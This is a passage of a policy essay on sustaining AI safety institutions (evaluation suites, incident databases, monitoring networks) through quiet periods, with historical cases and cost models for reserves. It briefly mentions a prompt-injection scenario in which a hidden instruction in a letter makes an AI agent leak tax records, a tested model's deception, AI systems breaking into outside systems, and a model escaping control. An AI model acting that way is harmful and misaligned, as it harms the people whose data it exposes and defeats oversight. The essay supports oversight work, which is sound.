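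In a policy brief for a United Nations University research centre, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and other activities with its own past record, which helps to distinguish a temporary lull from a lasting decline. But an AI network could hold more meetings every year without ever discussing severe harm. Gray notes that some organisations persist by taking on new missions even though cooperation on the original one has stopped.

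### Listening for nuclear tests

For almost thirty years, the monitoring network for nuclear explosions has served a treaty that has never taken legal effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and a Preparatory Commission began building the network the following year. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states had ratified it by September 2026. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

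The treaty body, CTBTO, runs the network. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others collect radioactive particles and gases that an explosion may release. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations, or 91 per cent, were certified and working.

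Member states pay for this through assessed contributions, and the largest payer has been unreliable. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, which was supposed to pay nearly a quarter of the $100 million annual budget, had lost its vote because it owed $38 million. That debt equaled about a year and a half of its dues. Officials feared that other countries would follow its example.

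The problem has returned. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 91 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 21 June and 28 that had paid part. The United States and 67 other signatories were on neither list. The United States was also not among the 104 states listed as having paid in full for 2025. In a 2026 statement to members, the EU noted that collection had improved slightly since the end of 2025, but asked what the secretariat would do if the dues remained unpaid. By August, funding problems were threatening the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

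Members have also been slow to pay for upkeep. The secretariat has put off replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep running equipment that has passed its useful life. In late 2025 the members nevertheless froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms, so rising prices will reduce what it can buy. A director who counted only working stations would not see this problem until the old equipment began to fail.

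### Did tsunami warnings keep the network alive?

Instruments that detect nuclear explosions can also detect undersea earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the organisation began sharing data with tsunami warning centres. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons can therefore benefit from the network every year.

This second use probably helped the network survive, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. Members had already been building and funding it for about eight years when the tsunami struck. The warnings also did not lead the United States to pay on time, either in 2007 or more recently.

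The pattern of construction also suggests that members were not paying mainly for tsunami warnings. Ground and ocean sensors are the most useful for those warnings, and 166 of the 181 planned stations of those types (92 per cent) were certified by the end of 2025. So were 127 of the 140 planned stations that detect sound in the air or collect radioactive material (91 per cent). Members who mainly wanted tsunami warnings would have had little reason to complete the second group almost as fully as the first. The comparison is not decisive, because the treaty specifies the stations and the other types also have some civil uses.

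The original purpose also remained important. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Members therefore had reasons to keep the monitoring network beyond its civil uses. The danger continued, they had an agreed formula for dues, and the expensive network already worked.

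The network is a closer parallel to AI safety than NATO is, because the danger continued while attention faded. It added a civil use without giving up the sensors that only a test ban needs. An AI institute could do the same by having new users help pay for shared staff and equipment, without giving them the power to remove the tests for severe harm.

### Everyday work for AI tests and records

Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends policies that both reduce AI risks and serve goals governments already have. For example, an institute that tracks the capabilities of new models can help ministers spot useful applications as well as threats. She insists that the second benefit must be real, and warns against presenting a safety policy as something else. Such honesty is also practical, because a customer who finds that a test does not meet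 its needs will stop paying for it.

Government purchasing is probably the easiest place to start. Suppose a tax office wants an AI agent to read letters from the public. The office needs to know whether someone could hide an instruction in a letter that makes the agent send out other people's tax records. Evaluators could check this with much of the same software and many of the same secure computers they use to test whether an agent can attack a network. The tax office would need the answer regardless of how worried its minister was about catastrophe.

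Insurers could use the incident database to price cover for AI errors, which requires knowing how often losses happen and how large they are. They might pay for well-classified records, and could require customers to report incidents as a condition of cover. The database would then receive more reports in years when companies might otherwise lose interest.

Technical standards already provide some steady work. According to NIST, the American commerce secretary instructed CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI has since published draft guidance on automated tests and brought that experience to the International Network. Companies that have built products around a standard have a reason to want it maintained.

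| Everyday use | What it shares with severe-harm work | What it may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for government purchase | Testers, secure computers, software for running tests | Models that no department wants to buy |
| Records for insurers | Incident reports and their classification | Catastrophes too large for any policy to cover |
| Technical standards | Methods, scoring rules, expert staff | New dangers that members cannot yet measure reliably |

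A director who sets a low price for purchasing tests to attract government departments could reduce the testing for severe harm that this income was supposed to support. Suppose the evaluation suite has $6 million of fixed costs and normally spends $4 million on tests for severe harm. In a quiet period, its members cut their contributions from $10 million to $7 million, which leaves only $1 million for those tests. If departments pay $3 million for purchasing tests that cost $2 million to run, the suite can use the surplus to raise its spending on severe-harm tests to $2 million. If they pay only $1.5 million, that spending falls to $500,000.

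Profitable work can crowd out an institution's safety work. A department about to sign a contract has a deadline, while a test for a danger that may never appear can usually wait another month. If the same people do both kinds of testing, they will tend to do the department's test first. The people who run the suite should therefore reserve some of the testers' time for severe harm, and customers should not be able to buy that time.

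### Measurement without the word "safety"

In December 2025, the International Network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name, which could be useful adaptation or drift. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members also confirmed a new mandate, and the AI Security Institute says the network "re-focused" on the science of evaluation.

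There is a good case for the change. In Wallander's terms, reliable measurement is a general asset, because governments need trustworthy test results whether they want to buy AI, regulate it or promote their own industry. Measurement also gives members without a leading AI company something they can use, such as tests in their own languages. The United States founded the network, but the current US administration dislikes talk of safety. A more neutral name may have made it easier for the country to stay, although no public evidence shows that it would otherwise have left.

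A government can measure AI well without looking for severe dangers. An accurate test of how well models translate legal documents would satisfy a mandate for measurement science just as well as a test of whether they can help someone make a biological weapon. The network's members have not settled whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Participants correctly noted that some useful tests do not measure risk. But if none of the network's tests needs a risk model, nobody has to explain what danger the work as a whole is meant to detect.

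The evidence so far doesn't show that the change has weakened severe-harm testing. The British institute went on to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported the deception it found. Members also discussed how open they should be about methods when a model has dangerous capabilities. But individual members chose to do this work, and a future government could choose differently without breaking any of the network's rules.

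The new name is therefore acceptable, but the network also needs a written duty. Members could agree that every year at least two institutes will test each of the most capable new models for a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical computer systems. The network would publish which institutes had done the tests. This duty would serve the same purpose as NATO's promise of mutual defence, which its members kept while using the alliance for other things.

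### How to recognise mission drift

The most direct sign of drift is a fall in work aimed at severe harm, but that work's share of testing can mislead. In the purchasing-test example, severe-harm work fell from all of the suite's testing budget to half when the new customers arrived. Without those customers, the share would have stayed at 100 per cent, but spending on severe-harm work would have been only half what it was with them. Funders should look at both the share and the amount spent, and ask what the institute could have afforded without its other work.

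Funders also need to check the quality of the severe-harm tests. An institute can report that it has maintained its programme while running an old biological test that gives the same result for every new model. Funders could ask when evaluators last made each test harder, how many experienced people work on it, and whether its result could still change a decision. If managers repeatedly move specialists from these tests to paid work without replacing them, the institute is drifting from its purpose, even if its published list of tests stays the same.

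Another good sign is that the institute still publishes unwelcome results. Suppose it completes 40 tests in a year, and 30 of the results please the developer while 10 do not. If it publishes 27 of the welcome results and 4 of the unwelcome ones, readers will see bad news in 13 per cent of its reports, although 25 per cent of its tests produced bad news. Readers cannot discover this from the reports alone. The institute should therefore record each test with an outside reviewer before running it, and later explain why any result was not published.

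Some results have to stay secret because the details could help an attacker. The institute can still say that it ran the test and whether the model passed, and give the details to members with adequate security. Funders should also compare how long it takes to publish results that are favorable and unfavorable to a developer. If favorable results come out in a month and unfavorable ones take eight, the delay may reflect pressure from the developer or a government, even if nobody has openly refused publication.

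A decline in these measures needs an explanation, but it isn't always a sign of drift. Tests with safeguards off might show that a particular danger has fallen, in which case evaluators should spend less time on it. They might also move money from work on one severe harm to work on another that has become more serious. The change is drift if they made it because other work was easier to win support for, rather than because of evidence about the danger. Institutes should write down the reason when they make the change, since a few years later it will be hard to tell which reason it was.

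## Deciding whether to continue, keep a reserve or close

The danger an institution was founded to monitor may pass even if the institution has kept to its purpose. The $10 million a year spent on the evaluation suite could then pay for something else, and its testers could work on problems that still need them. Funders who keep the suite open out of habit may end up with one of Gray's zombies. They can also reduce it to a reserve, with the smallest staff, data and equipment from which full work can restart quickly.

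### Two centres for one date

Many twentieth-century computers stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, a fault known as Y2K. Officials from more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998 and saw the need for an international body to coordinate repairs. According to the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), the centre opened in February 1999 and was due to disband on 1 March 2000. It sent a bulletin about every ten days to correspondents in more than 170 countries, and 159 countries reported their status to it before and after the date change.

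The centre cost little. infoDev, a World Bank programme that helped to pay for it, had received just over $39 million from donors for Y2K work. infoDev's *Annual Report 2000* (2000) puts coordination, which covered both the programme's administration and the centre, at 8 per cent of spending. The centre therefore received at most about $3 million from that fund. Several governments also gave it help in kind.

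Closing it was sensible, because the date had passed and no serious failures had followed. But some repairs had only postponed the danger. AP's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* (2000) reports that a common repair made computers treat the change of century as about 30 years away, so they would need repairing again by around 2030. A careful closing plan would have left a list of those systems with an organisation likely to still exist then.

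The United States had also built a national centre, for $50 million, and its closure was more controversial. *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) describes how the White House budget office dismantled it that spring, as planned from the start. The federal emergency agency received about $4 million worth of its equipment. Attackers had disabled several websites in February, and security officials wanted to use the centre to coordinate recovery from a larger attack. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG offered to pay its operating costs for a year if the government would host it.

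Sally Katzen of the budget office replied that the centre's success came mostly from the partnerships people had formed there, which did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks". Her critics agreed about the partnerships but feared that people would lose touch without somewhere to meet. *Y2K center director laments what might have been* (Dorobek, 2000) reports that the centre's director, Peter Kind, later called the closure a missed "golden opportunity".

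Since both sides valued the same thing, the government could have given up the building and kept the contacts by maintaining a current list of names and holding a joint exercise each year. Some of this happened informally. AP found in December 2000 that the international planners still regularly wrote to and phoned each other. The law that created the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had set 29 February 2000 as the committee's last day, and the chairman, Robert Bennett, then formed a Senate working group on network security. But informal contacts last only as long as the people involved stay in related jobs.

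### Smallpox after the last case

The WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980. Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020) reports the WHO's estimate that the campaign cost $300 million and has saved well over $1 billion every year since. At that rate, the savings covered the cost in less than four months. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, gives a similar cost of $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid about two-thirds of that.

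Governments could make most of those savings only by stopping work. Continuing to vaccinate everyone as a precaution would have cost money and occasionally killed people through complications from the vaccine. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, 103 countries still vaccinated routinely at the end of 1979, 52 did a year later, and none did by the end of 1985.

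The WHO planned this reduction in detail. A commission of experts wrote 19 recommendations, and the member states adopted them on the day they declared smallpox eradicated. The WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) says that a committee reviewed progress every year from 1981 to 1984 and again in 1986. A small unit of three doctors (later two), an operations officer and support staff carried out the plan, and all of them had worked on the eradication campaign. Regional offices moved their remaining smallpox work into their general disease-control and immunisation programmes.

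The commission wanted the WHO to keep enough smallpox vaccine for 200 million people, and by the end of 1985 the WHO had enough for about 300 million. Storage cost $21,000 a year and testing another $3,000, not counting the unit's salaries. *Post-Eradication Operations* says this reserve made it much easier for governments to stop vaccinating people and producing vaccine. A reserve may also make it easier to scale back AI safety institutions, since a minister who is nervous about closing one may agree to shrink it if its work can be restarted.

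In 1986 the committee decided that the WHO no longer needed a large reserve of smallpox vaccine because an emergency was so unlikely. The WHO gradually reduced the reserve to about 2.5 million doses, according to its *Global smallpox vaccine reserve* (2004). Governments then began to worry that terrorists might release the virus. *Current status of smallpox vaccine* (LeDuc and Becher, 1999) reported that the world had about 60 million doses left and was making very little more. By 2004 the WHO was planning to expand its own stock to at least 5 million doses and to ask countries to pledge at least 200 million more, the amount the commission had recommended in 1979. A 2022 review, *Monkeypox*, puts the pledges at only a little over 30 million.

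Storing and testing the full reserve from 1986 to 2004 would have cost about $430,000 at the old rate, or $24,000 a year. If we assume the reserve would have prevented $1 billion of losses in an outbreak (an invented figure), that was worth paying even if the yearly chance of an outbreak was only one in 40,000. Salaries would have added to the cost, and some of the vaccine might have spoiled. But LeDuc and Jahrling said in *Strengthening national preparedness for smallpox* (2001) that virtually all lots of the American vaccine were still potent after about 20 years.

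The 1986 decision caused no known harm, because smallpox did not return, but it still looks like a poor saving. The commission had considered laboratory escapes and infection from animals, whereas the later fear was of a deliberate attack. Payers who estimate the chance that a danger will return should add something for causes nobody has thought of.

### The cost of each choice

The evaluation suite can illustrate how to compare the three choices, using invented figures. Full operation costs $10 million a year and is assumed, for simplicity, to prevent any extra losses when the danger returns. If the payers have closed the suite by then, they must spend $40 million to rebuild it and lose $50 million a year for two years, a total of $140 million. A reserve costs $3 million a year and reduces that total to $35 million, which is $10 million to restart the suite plus $25 million for half a year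 of losses.

Let *q* be the chance that the danger returns in a given year. The expected yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are 10 for full operation, 140*q* for closure and 3 + 35*q* for the reserve. Closure and the reserve cost the same when *q* is about 2.9 per cent (140*q* = 3 + 35*q*). The reserve and full operation cost the same when *q* is 20 per cent (3 + 35*q* = 10).

| Yearly chance of return | Close | Keep a reserve | Full operation | Cheapest |
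|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.4m | $3.35m | $10m | Close |
| 5% | $7m | $4.75m | $10m | Reserve |
| 10% | $14m | $6.5m | $10m | Reserve |
| 25% | $35m | $11.75m | $10m | Full operation |

Without the option of a reserve, payers would close the suite if *q* were below about 7 per cent and pay for all of it otherwise. People arguing over whether to close or save an institution can therefore overlook a reserve even when it is the cheapest choice for both sides.

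Quiet years alone take a long time to justify closure. The funder described earlier could not tell whether the yearly chance of a serious incident was 10 per cent or 2 per cent. If any such incident counts as a return of the danger, the reserve is still the cheapest choice after five quiet years, and closure becomes cheapest only after about 25.

This calculation applies when a danger has receded but might return. AI models broke into outside systems several times in 2026, so the funders of an AI evaluation suite do not face this choice yet.

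### How the answer moves

A neglected reserve becomes slower and more expensive to restart. If every year of neglect adds $5 million to the restart cost and three months to the delay, then after four years a return costs $30 million plus a year and a half of losses, or $105 million in total. The reserve is then never the cheapest choice, because closure is cheapest if *q* is below about 7 per cent and full operation is cheapest above that. At a *q* of 10 per cent, payers who did not know about the decay would expect the reserve to cost $6.5 million a year, but its real expected cost would be $13.5 million, more than that of the full suite.

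The reserve costs 30 per cent as much as full operation, so it can be the cheapest choice only if it removes more than 30 per cent of the cost of a return. A director who proposes a cheap reserve should be able to show from an actual exercise how much time and money it would save.

Larger losses make every cut harder to justify. If losses are $500 million a year instead of $50 million, closure is cheapest only below about 0.4 per cent, and full operation is cheapest above about 2.7 per cent. Payers would then need very strong evidence of safety before reducing the suite.

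The price of rebuilding matters less than the time it takes. The price can fall sharply while an institution is closed, as the International Y2K Cooperation Center found with software repairs. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to rise above $4, but better tools cut it to a few cents. Countries that started late did about as well as those that started early. If AI tools similarly cut the cost of rebuilding the evaluation suite from $40 million to $10 million, the point at which a reserve becomes cheaper than closure would rise only from 2.9 to 4 per cent. Most of the cost of closure comes from the two years without a working suite, so payers should first ask how long rebuilding would take.

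Often nobody can estimate *q* with any confidence. If experts can say only that it lies between 1 and 15 per cent, payers can compare the most that each choice could cost above the best choice. Closure could cost $12.75 million a year more if *q* were 15 per cent, and full operation could cost $8.6 million a year more if *q* were 1 per cent. The reserve would cost at most about $2 million a year more. It would still have the lowest maximum extra cost if the experts' upper figure were 40 per cent.

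This method favours compromise, and a director can exploit that by exaggerating the uncertainty. People whose jobs do not depend on the answer should therefore choose the range. They should also say what evidence would narrow it, because otherwise keeping a reserve could become a way to avoid deciding.

### What an AI reserve must keep

A vaccine reserve is mostly doses that keep for decades in a freezer. An AI reserve has to depend more on people, because many of its tests will be out of date by the time they are needed. Besides stored doses, advisers on the WHO's 2004 plan wanted at least two factories on standby, each able to make at least 20 million doses. The equivalent for an evaluation suite is a small team that can write a new test quickly.

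| | Evaluation suite | Incident database | Monitoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and formats | Past results, testing software, scoring rules and unpublished questions | All records and the guide to classifying them, in a format that other software can read | Agreed methods and past reports |
| Staff | Testers who can write new questions | Someone to receive and check reports | A coordinator and a named contact in each institute |
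| Legal agreements | Access to models before release | Confidentiality for those who report | Permission to share findings and warnings |
| Yearly exercise | Test one current model within 30 days | Classify a batch of practice reports | Send a practice warning and time the replies |

The $3 million could pay for eight people at $200,000 each, $600,000 of secure computing and storage, a $500,000 exercise and $300,000 of new test questions. Staff are more than half of the cost, so a funder looking for savings may want to cut them. But without people who understand the stored software, the reserve could take almost as long to restart as a closed institution.

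The incident database is the hardest to scale back, because investigators may never be able to fill a gap in its records. In reserve, it should still accept every report and leave detailed analysis until later. A monitoring network can scale back much further by meeting less often, provided its members still answer one another's warnings.

An institution that keeps a reserve should also discard items that no longer suit its purpose. In 1984 the WHO held about 7 million doses of smallpox vaccine that could be given only with jet injectors, which its advisers thought less suitable for an emergency than forked needles. The donor countries did not want the doses back, so the WHO destroyed them. An AI institute should likewise drop a test written for chatbots if evaluators can learn nothing about agents from it, and spend the money on a new one.

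Some stored material is dangerous in itself. Two high-security laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, still hold smallpox virus. According to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*, a review that covers smallpox vaccines, the WHO's members agreed in 1996 to destroy the virus in 1999. As the date approached, they postponed the destruction to the end of 2002 so that scientists could use the virus to develop better tests and treatments. The WHO reported that this work was continuing in 2018, when an advisory committee assessed ten research projects.

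There were good reasons for that research, but each extension also prolonged the risk of an accident. An AI reserve with eight staff would face a smaller version of the problem with its unpublished questions about biological weapons. It should keep only the questions it expects to use, under the same security as in full operation. For the rest, it would be enough to record what each question measured and how models scored.

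### How a reserve fails without notice

The smallpox reserve had two depots, in Geneva and New Delhi, so that one accident could not destroy all the vaccine. The vaccine was supposed to stay at −20 °C, but the temperature in New Delhi varied between −10 °C and +10 °C, and a visiting refrigeration expert could not solve the problem. Heavy rain then flooded the depot and ruined the liquid needed to prepare the vaccine for use. The vaccine itself passed its tests, and in 1984 the WHO moved it to Geneva. Attempts to find a second country failed because Japanese and American veterinary authorities feared that vaccine grown on calf skin might carry foot-and-mouth disease. The WHO's advisers settled for dividing the stock between Geneva and Lausanne, 60 kilometres apart.

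Regular testing found other faults. Between 1981 and 1983, a Dutch laboratory discovered that six batches, including 1.9 million American doses, had lost strength. They presumably looked the same as the good batches, and the WHO could remove them because it had paid $3,000 a year for testing.

An AI reserve can also decay without anyone noticing. The access agreement may name an official who left two years ago, or the testing software may no longer run on current computers. Unpublished test questions may have leaked into a developer's training data. Managers may also lend staff to more urgent projects, so that only three of the eight people on the payroll have recently run a test. A practice exercise with a current model would find these faults, most of which an inventory would miss.

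Emergencies can still expose a weakness that nobody looked for. The New York Board of Trade, a commodities exchange, kept an empty backup trading floor and had to use it after the attacks of September 2001. eWeek's *IT Puts N.Y. Back in Business* reports that the site had cost $250,000 a year and that the main problem was an inadequate phone system. An exercise with every trader on the phone might have revealed this. An AI reserve should therefore sometimes practise with all the people and institutes it would need in an emergency.

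The funders should see the results of every exercise. If the reserve has promised to test a new model within 30 days and takes 90, they are paying for protection they do not have. They can pay to repair the reserve, return to full operation or close it.

### Who may restart the work

The WHO would release its smallpox vaccine only after doctors and laboratories had confirmed a suspected case. In the early 1980s it still received about 20 reports of suspected smallpox a year, and every one turned out to be something else, such as chickenpox or measles. Without this check, officials might have started a needless vaccination campaign.

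Such a check works only if someone can still recognise the danger. By 2004 the WHO feared that doctors who had never seen smallpox would miss the first cases. LeDuc and Jahrling wrote that most research on the virus had stopped once it was eradicated, and that diagnosis had not changed in two decades. An AI reserve should therefore include people who follow new models closely enough to know when the old signs of danger no longer apply.

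The payers of the evaluation suite could agree on these triggers before they reduce it:

- Two member institutes confirm that a model has caused serious harm or escaped its developer's control.
- Near misses stay at more than twice the expected number for six months, after allowing for growth in use.
- A new model fails a severe-harm test with its safeguards off, when the previous year's models passed it.

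Restarting quickly would save a lot of money. If ministers took six months to approve a restart, the invented losses would rise by $25 million, and a return would cost $60 million instead of $35 million. The reserve would then be cheaper than full operation only up to a *q* of about 12 per cent, instead of 20 per cent.

The head of the reserve should therefore be able to spend the first $1 million, on a month of urgent testing, without anyone else's approval. If the testing would prevent a six-month delay in a real emergency but be wasted in a false alarm, it is worth funding whenever the warning has more than about a 4 per cent chance of being real. Staff would first have to rule out obvious mistakes, because responding to 20 false alarms a year would cost twice as much as full operation.

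The head should not control the other $9 million, since a restart would give the head a larger budget and more staff. The technical directors of any two member institutes could release the money together. Ministers could stop the restart by majority vote within 30 days, but the work would go ahead if they did nothing. No single government should have a veto, because the danger might come from one of its own companies.

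The whole $10 million has to be in the reserve's account from the beginning, in addition to its yearly budget. Otherwise the directors could order a restart and then have to wait for the same ministers to provide the money.
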